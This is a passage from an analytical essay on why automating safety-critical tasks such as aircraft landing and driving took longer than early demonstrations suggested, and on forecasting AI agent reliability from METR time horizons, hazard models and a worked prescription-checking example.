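However, all three channels depend on the same radio signal from the ground. International standards therefore require that transmitters held to the strictest level send a dangerously wrong signal undetected in no more than about one landing in two billion. Controllers must also keep aircraft and vehicles out of areas where they could distort the signal, which means leaving more space between landings.

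A landing at Munich in November 2011 showed what can happen without that protection. The crew of a Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 chose an automatic landing in weather that did not require one, so controllers were not keeping the sensitive area clear. A departing aircraft disturbed the radio beam, and the 777 veered off the runway. Nobody was hurt. The equipment on board had followed a distorted signal, and its low failure rate had not been calculated for those conditions.

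Airline pilots still land by hand most of the time. The pilot and writer Patrick Smith estimates that less than 1% of landings are automatic. Even in fog, pilots set up the automatic landing system, supervise it and decide whether to continue, so airlines have never used it unattended. In 2020, US regulators approved a system for small aircraft that can choose an airport and land if the pilot is incapacitated. It first landed an aircraft in a real emergency in December 2025, when a King Air with two pilots on board landed in Colorado.

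The table compares the five cases. "Unattended" means that no human checks or completes individual cases.

| Task | Automated early | Time to wide unattended use | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Six vehicles finished a race in traffic in 2007 | 13 years to the first public service; still a tiny share of driving after 19 | Rare situations, then the cost of expansion |
| Reading addresses | Under half of addresses in the 1990s | About 99% of addresses 42 years after the first readers; people type in the rest | Handwriting |
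| Translation | All of the 60 or so chosen sentences in 1954 | 50 to 60 years for everyday text; not reached for critical medical text | General knowledge, then rare harmful errors and legal rules |
| Radiology | Software assistance on about three-quarters of Medicare mammograms in 2008, none of them read unattended | Not reached | Unusual findings and unfamiliar hospitals, along with law and pay |
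| Landing aircraft | The whole landing, on equipped runways, in 1965 | Seven years to approval in thick fog, but airline pilots still supervise | Need for special equipment and protected runways |

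## What past delays imply for forecasts

Driverless cars, address-reading machines and machine translation all took much longer to reach wide use without human help than their early results suggested. Some forecasters expect the same of today's AI. Their argument has four steps:

1. Early systems succeed mostly on common cases.
2. Rare cases take far more work per case than common ones.
3. Where a mistake can kill someone, a system must handle the rare cases before people can leave it alone.
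4. Unattended use therefore begins years after the first convincing demonstration.

History supports the claim about common cases well. DARPA's 2007 race had no pedestrians, and the 1954 translation program had a vocabulary of 250 words. Rarer cases also take more exposure to address. If faults are spread evenly across levels of rarity, each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, requires ten times as much total exposure.

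Operators can often pass rare cases to people or avoid the conditions in which they arise, as Waymo does with its remote staff and limited service areas. The claim that a system must handle these cases itself is therefore too strong, and the argument applies in full only to systems that must work everywhere without help.

Even if the premises are true, the length of the delay depends on how long each additional nine of reliability takes. Going from one failure in 100 cases to one in 100,000 takes six years at two years per nine, but six months at two months per nine. Much of the disagreement between forecasters is about this pace.

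### The march of nines and "normal technology"

Andrej Karpathy led AI development for Tesla's driver-assistance system for about five years. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, recorded in October 2025, he called the work a "march of nines" in which each nine takes the same amount of work. A demonstration that succeeds 90% of the time has only the first nine. He estimated that Tesla got through two or three nines while he was there, which works out to one every 20 to 30 months.

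Karpathy is unimpressed by demonstrations, especially those prepared for the occasion. He trusts a demonstration more if he can try it himself, but thinks that making a product still means dealing with "all these different pockets of behavior that need patching". He expects the same of software whose mistakes have serious consequences, but not of programs people write with AI for fun.

Each additional nine requires ten times as much exposure, but it can still take the constant amount of work he describes if the number of systems in use also grows about tenfold in the time it takes to gain a nine. A company that can't expand its fleet that fast should expect each nine to take longer than the last.

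In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They present this as the median outcome and give no probabilities. They argue that new AI methods, the products that use them, and people's adoption of those products each advance at a different speed, so a better model doesn't immediately change how a hospital works.

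This view doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote that readers who adopted the view because GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood it.

By July 2026 the thesis had an explicit exception. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended it "unless and until" something breaks the trend, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. He still did not expect any single laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work.

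In a later note, Narayanan writes that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. He expects AI to take over any task that people can specify, leaving people the hard-to-specify work between tasks. He acknowledges that AI may soon overcome its current weaknesses in creativity and judgement. The software example is good evidence that automating tasks doesn't automate a whole job, but it doesn't show how quickly failure rates fall.

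### Reasons to expect a shorter delay

People remember stalled projects better than smooth ones. Suppose engineers automate 100 tasks and 20 of the projects stall. If writers later describe 80% of the stalled projects and 10% of the others, readers will hear of 16 stalls and eight successes, so two-thirds of the projects they know about will have stalled, compared with a fifth of all projects. The US Postal Service's long struggle to automate the reading of handwriting makes a better story than its much quicker automation of large envelopes and magazines. To avoid this bias, a forecaster could list the tasks that engineers were starting to automate in some past year and follow all of them.

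Delays also had legal and economic causes, such as the rules on who may read mammograms and the cost of expanding Cruise. Anyone who counts these delays as technical will overestimate how hard the rare cases were. But a forecast of when unattended use will begin should allow for these delays, since new systems will also need permission and money.

General-purpose models may handle cases that older systems could not. The postal software could only read addresses, so engineers had to improve it for each new kind of mail. A model trained on a large share of the world's text and pictures may recognise a fallen sofa on a motorway even if no car in the fleet has encountered one. Language models already interpret Bar-Hillel's example, "The box was in the pen", correctly. If this ability carries over to safety-critical work, one round of training could remove thousands of rare faults.

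However, general-purpose models still perform much better on some tasks than others. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 79% of the company's jobs monitoring training runs without human help, but only 25% of its jobs writing the code that serves models to users. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR, a research group that evaluates AI, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

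AI also speeds up its own development, which no earlier technology in these histories did. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check these figures properly.

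The estimate nevertheless changed the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean AI so good that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than have the world's best researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up they now infer from METR's report.

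OpenAI announced in September that its AI could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. But it warns in *Research acceleration* (2026) that overall progress probably won't keep up with measures such as the amount of code written or experiments run, because research has many other bottlenecks.

Faster engineering doesn't make emergencies happen more often, so it doesn't shorten the wait for rare failures to appear. Suppose each additional nine of reliability takes ten months of engineering and ten months of use in which the remaining faults can show up. If AI doubles the speed of engineering, a nine takes 15 months instead of 20. If engineering took no time, a nine would take ten months. To go below ten months, developers would need simulators realistic enough to replace some of that use, or models that avoid faults nobody has seen.

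### How much more reliable agents have become

An AI agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents. They gave each agent 165 general tasks, such as finding information on the web, and 26 airline customer-service tasks, and had it try each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random.

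They measure how consistently an agent succeeds or fails by averaging

(2p − 1)²

over all tasks, where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that succeeds on three of its five attempts at every task scores 0.04. One that always succeeds on 60% of the tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1. Both are 60% accurate, but a developer can find out which tasks to withhold from the consistent agent.

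Accuracy rose much more than reliability over the 24 months. Overall reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the general ones. The agents handled broken tools well, but many still failed when the researchers reworded a request. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task.

The newest models broke the airline's rules much less often than earlier models, and their stated confidence was closer to their average success rate. But on the general tasks, their confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so a developer would have trouble using it to decide which cases to defer.

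These results support the historical argument, but they don't show how fast failure rates fall. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task scores only 0.64 for consistency, although it fails a quarter as often as the 60% accurate agent that scores 1. The tests are also too small to measure rare failures. An agent that completed all 26 airline tasks could still have a failure rate of about 11%, and repeating the same tasks wouldn't show how it handles others. Narayanan and Kapoor co-wrote the study, so it isn't independent support for their thesis.

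Rabanser and colleagues agree that a model capable enough never to fail would also be reliable, but they point out that current agents are far from that.

### What a 27-hour horizon implies

METR measures a model's capability by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model should succeed at half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, had found the same pace and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, which had not appeared by November.

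To estimate a horizon, METR pays skilled people to do the tasks, has the model try each one six times, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length. It publishes horizons for 50% and 80% success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

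The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to fill this gap in 2025. His constant-hazard model assumes that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal error in every minute of a task, however long it has been working. Success then declines like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon H as its half-life:

P(success on a task of length t) = 2^(−t/H)

The longest task on which the agent succeeds with probability q is therefore

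t = H × log₂(1/q)

A 27-hour horizon shrinks to about 23 minutes for 99% success, because log₂(1/0.99) is 0.0145, and to about two minutes for 99.9%. Each additional nine of reliability shortens the horizon by about a factor of ten.

If the hazard is constant, an agent's 80% horizon should be 32% as long as its 50% horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for two OpenAI models from 2025, which can be used to check this. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 44 minutes, but METR measured 25. The 80% horizon for o3 should have been 30 minutes, but METR measured 20. Both agents were less reliable on short tasks than a constant hazard implies.

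That difference becomes much larger at 99%. The table uses two other curves to show what a 27-hour horizon would imply if the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon were the same as GPT-5's. One curve is logistic, the type METR fits. The other assumes that the risk per minute is highest at the start of a task and then falls.

| Curve | 80% success | 99% success | 99.9% success |
|---|---|---|---|
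| Constant hazard | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Logistic | 4.9 hours | 6 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Falling hazard | 4.9 hours | 3 minutes | 5 seconds |

Part of the mismatch may be measurement error. METR (2026) warns that uncertainty about how long tasks take people tends to lower measured 80% horizons and, for the most capable models, raise measured 50% horizons. Correcting for it might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

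But agents' failures also depend heavily on the task. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent chance of success of about 50%, GPT-5 would have succeeded six times out of six on only about one task in 64. Retrying a failed task would therefore often not help.

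Length is an especially poor guide to difficulty for short tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. The constant-hazard model puts the 99.9% and 99% horizons at the two ends of this range, so it predicts a tenfold difference in failure rate between tasks that Fithian found to be nearly equally hard.

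### Why software tasks may mislead

METR's tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. An agent can often run its program, see an error and fix it before submitting the result, whereas a car that doesn't recognise a pedestrian may have no time to correct the mistake. METR found agents did worse on messier tasks, and expects time horizons to differ between kinds of work by several orders of magnitude.

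Task length also has little to do with why many safety-critical cases are hard. A human driver recognises a child in a costume in about a second. With a 27-hour horizon, the constant-hazard model gives a one-second task a failure rate of about seven in a million. But a camera system fails to recognise the child because its training data included too few costumes, and it may fail every time.

AI can perform much worse in real work than benchmarks suggest, even in software. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from METR's benchmark with data on how OpenAI and Google use their own models. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from jobs nobody could have finished, an objection Naam discusses.

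OpenAI's internal figures provide a separate estimate of the pace. Between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on jobs that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on jobs of four to eight hours. If the hazard is constant, the risk of failure per hour is proportional to −ln(success rate), so it fell by a factor of about 1.9 in both groups over those seven months. That pace adds one nine of reliability, a tenfold drop in risk, every 25 months, while METR's current trend implies one every 12 months.

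The constant-hazard model again fits the difference between short and long jobs poorly. It predicts that doubling a job's length squares the success rate, so a 46% success rate should have fallen to 21%. The agents succeeded 35% of the time, probably because many of their failures came from jobs that were too hard for them at any length.

### A worked forecast

Suppose a hypothetical AI checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations of medicines. In December 2026 it misses one dangerous combination in 100. A hospital will let it work without a pharmacist once it misses no more than one in 100,000, which is three nines better. In general,

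months needed = months per nine × log₁₀(present failure rate / required failure rate)

The table shows when the AI would reach this target and two others under different assumptions. The estimates for METR's trends are based on a constant hazard and tasks of a fixed length, so a tenfold longer horizon adds one nine of reliability. In the older trend, the horizon doubles every 196 days, as METR (2026) found for 2019 to 2025.

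| Assumption | Months per nine | One miss in 10,000 | One in 100,000 | One in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes progress twice as fast as METR's current trend | 6 | December 2027 | June 2028 | December 2028 |
| METR's current trend | 12 | December 2028 | December 2029 | December 2030 |
| METR's trend for 2019–2025 | 21 | June 2030 | March 2032 | December 2033 |
| OpenAI's internal jobs | 25 | February 2031 | March 2033 | April 2035 |
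| Slow end of Karpathy's estimate for Tesla | 30 | December 2031 | June 2034 | December 2036 |
| First nine takes 12 months, each later one twice as long as the last | 12, 24, 48, 96 | December 2029 | December 2033 | December 2041 |

For the hospital's target, the dates run from June 2028 to June 2034. None of these paces comes from checking prescriptions, so the hospital should replace them with its own as soon as it has measured the miss rate of two or three successive versions. For example, if the miss rate fell from one in 100 to one in 200 in six months, adding a nine (a tenfold reduction in misses) would take about 20 months at that pace.

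The pace of improvement affects the forecast more than a moderate error in the starting miss rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could make METR's horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If the AI's current miss rate were 2.3 times as high as the hospital thought, the AI would reach the target four months later if each nine takes 12 months, or 11 months later if each takes 30.

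Showing that the AI has met the target could take longer than meeting it. By the rule of three, the hospital needs the AI to catch 300,000 dangerous combinations without a miss. If the hospital belongs to a group that sees 1,000 a week, the test would take almost six years. On METR's current trend, the AI would meet the target in December 2029, but the group wouldn't have the evidence until about September 2035. That date also assumes that nobody changes the software during the test. A national network that saw 20,000 a week could finish in 15 weeks.

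The hospital could start sooner by automating only part of the work. Suppose the AI passes the most difficult fifth of prescriptions to a pharmacist and misses only one dangerous combination in 1,000 among the rest. It is then one nine closer to the target on the prescriptions it keeps. If each nine takes 12 to 30 months, the AI could work alone on those prescriptions one to two and a half years earlier.
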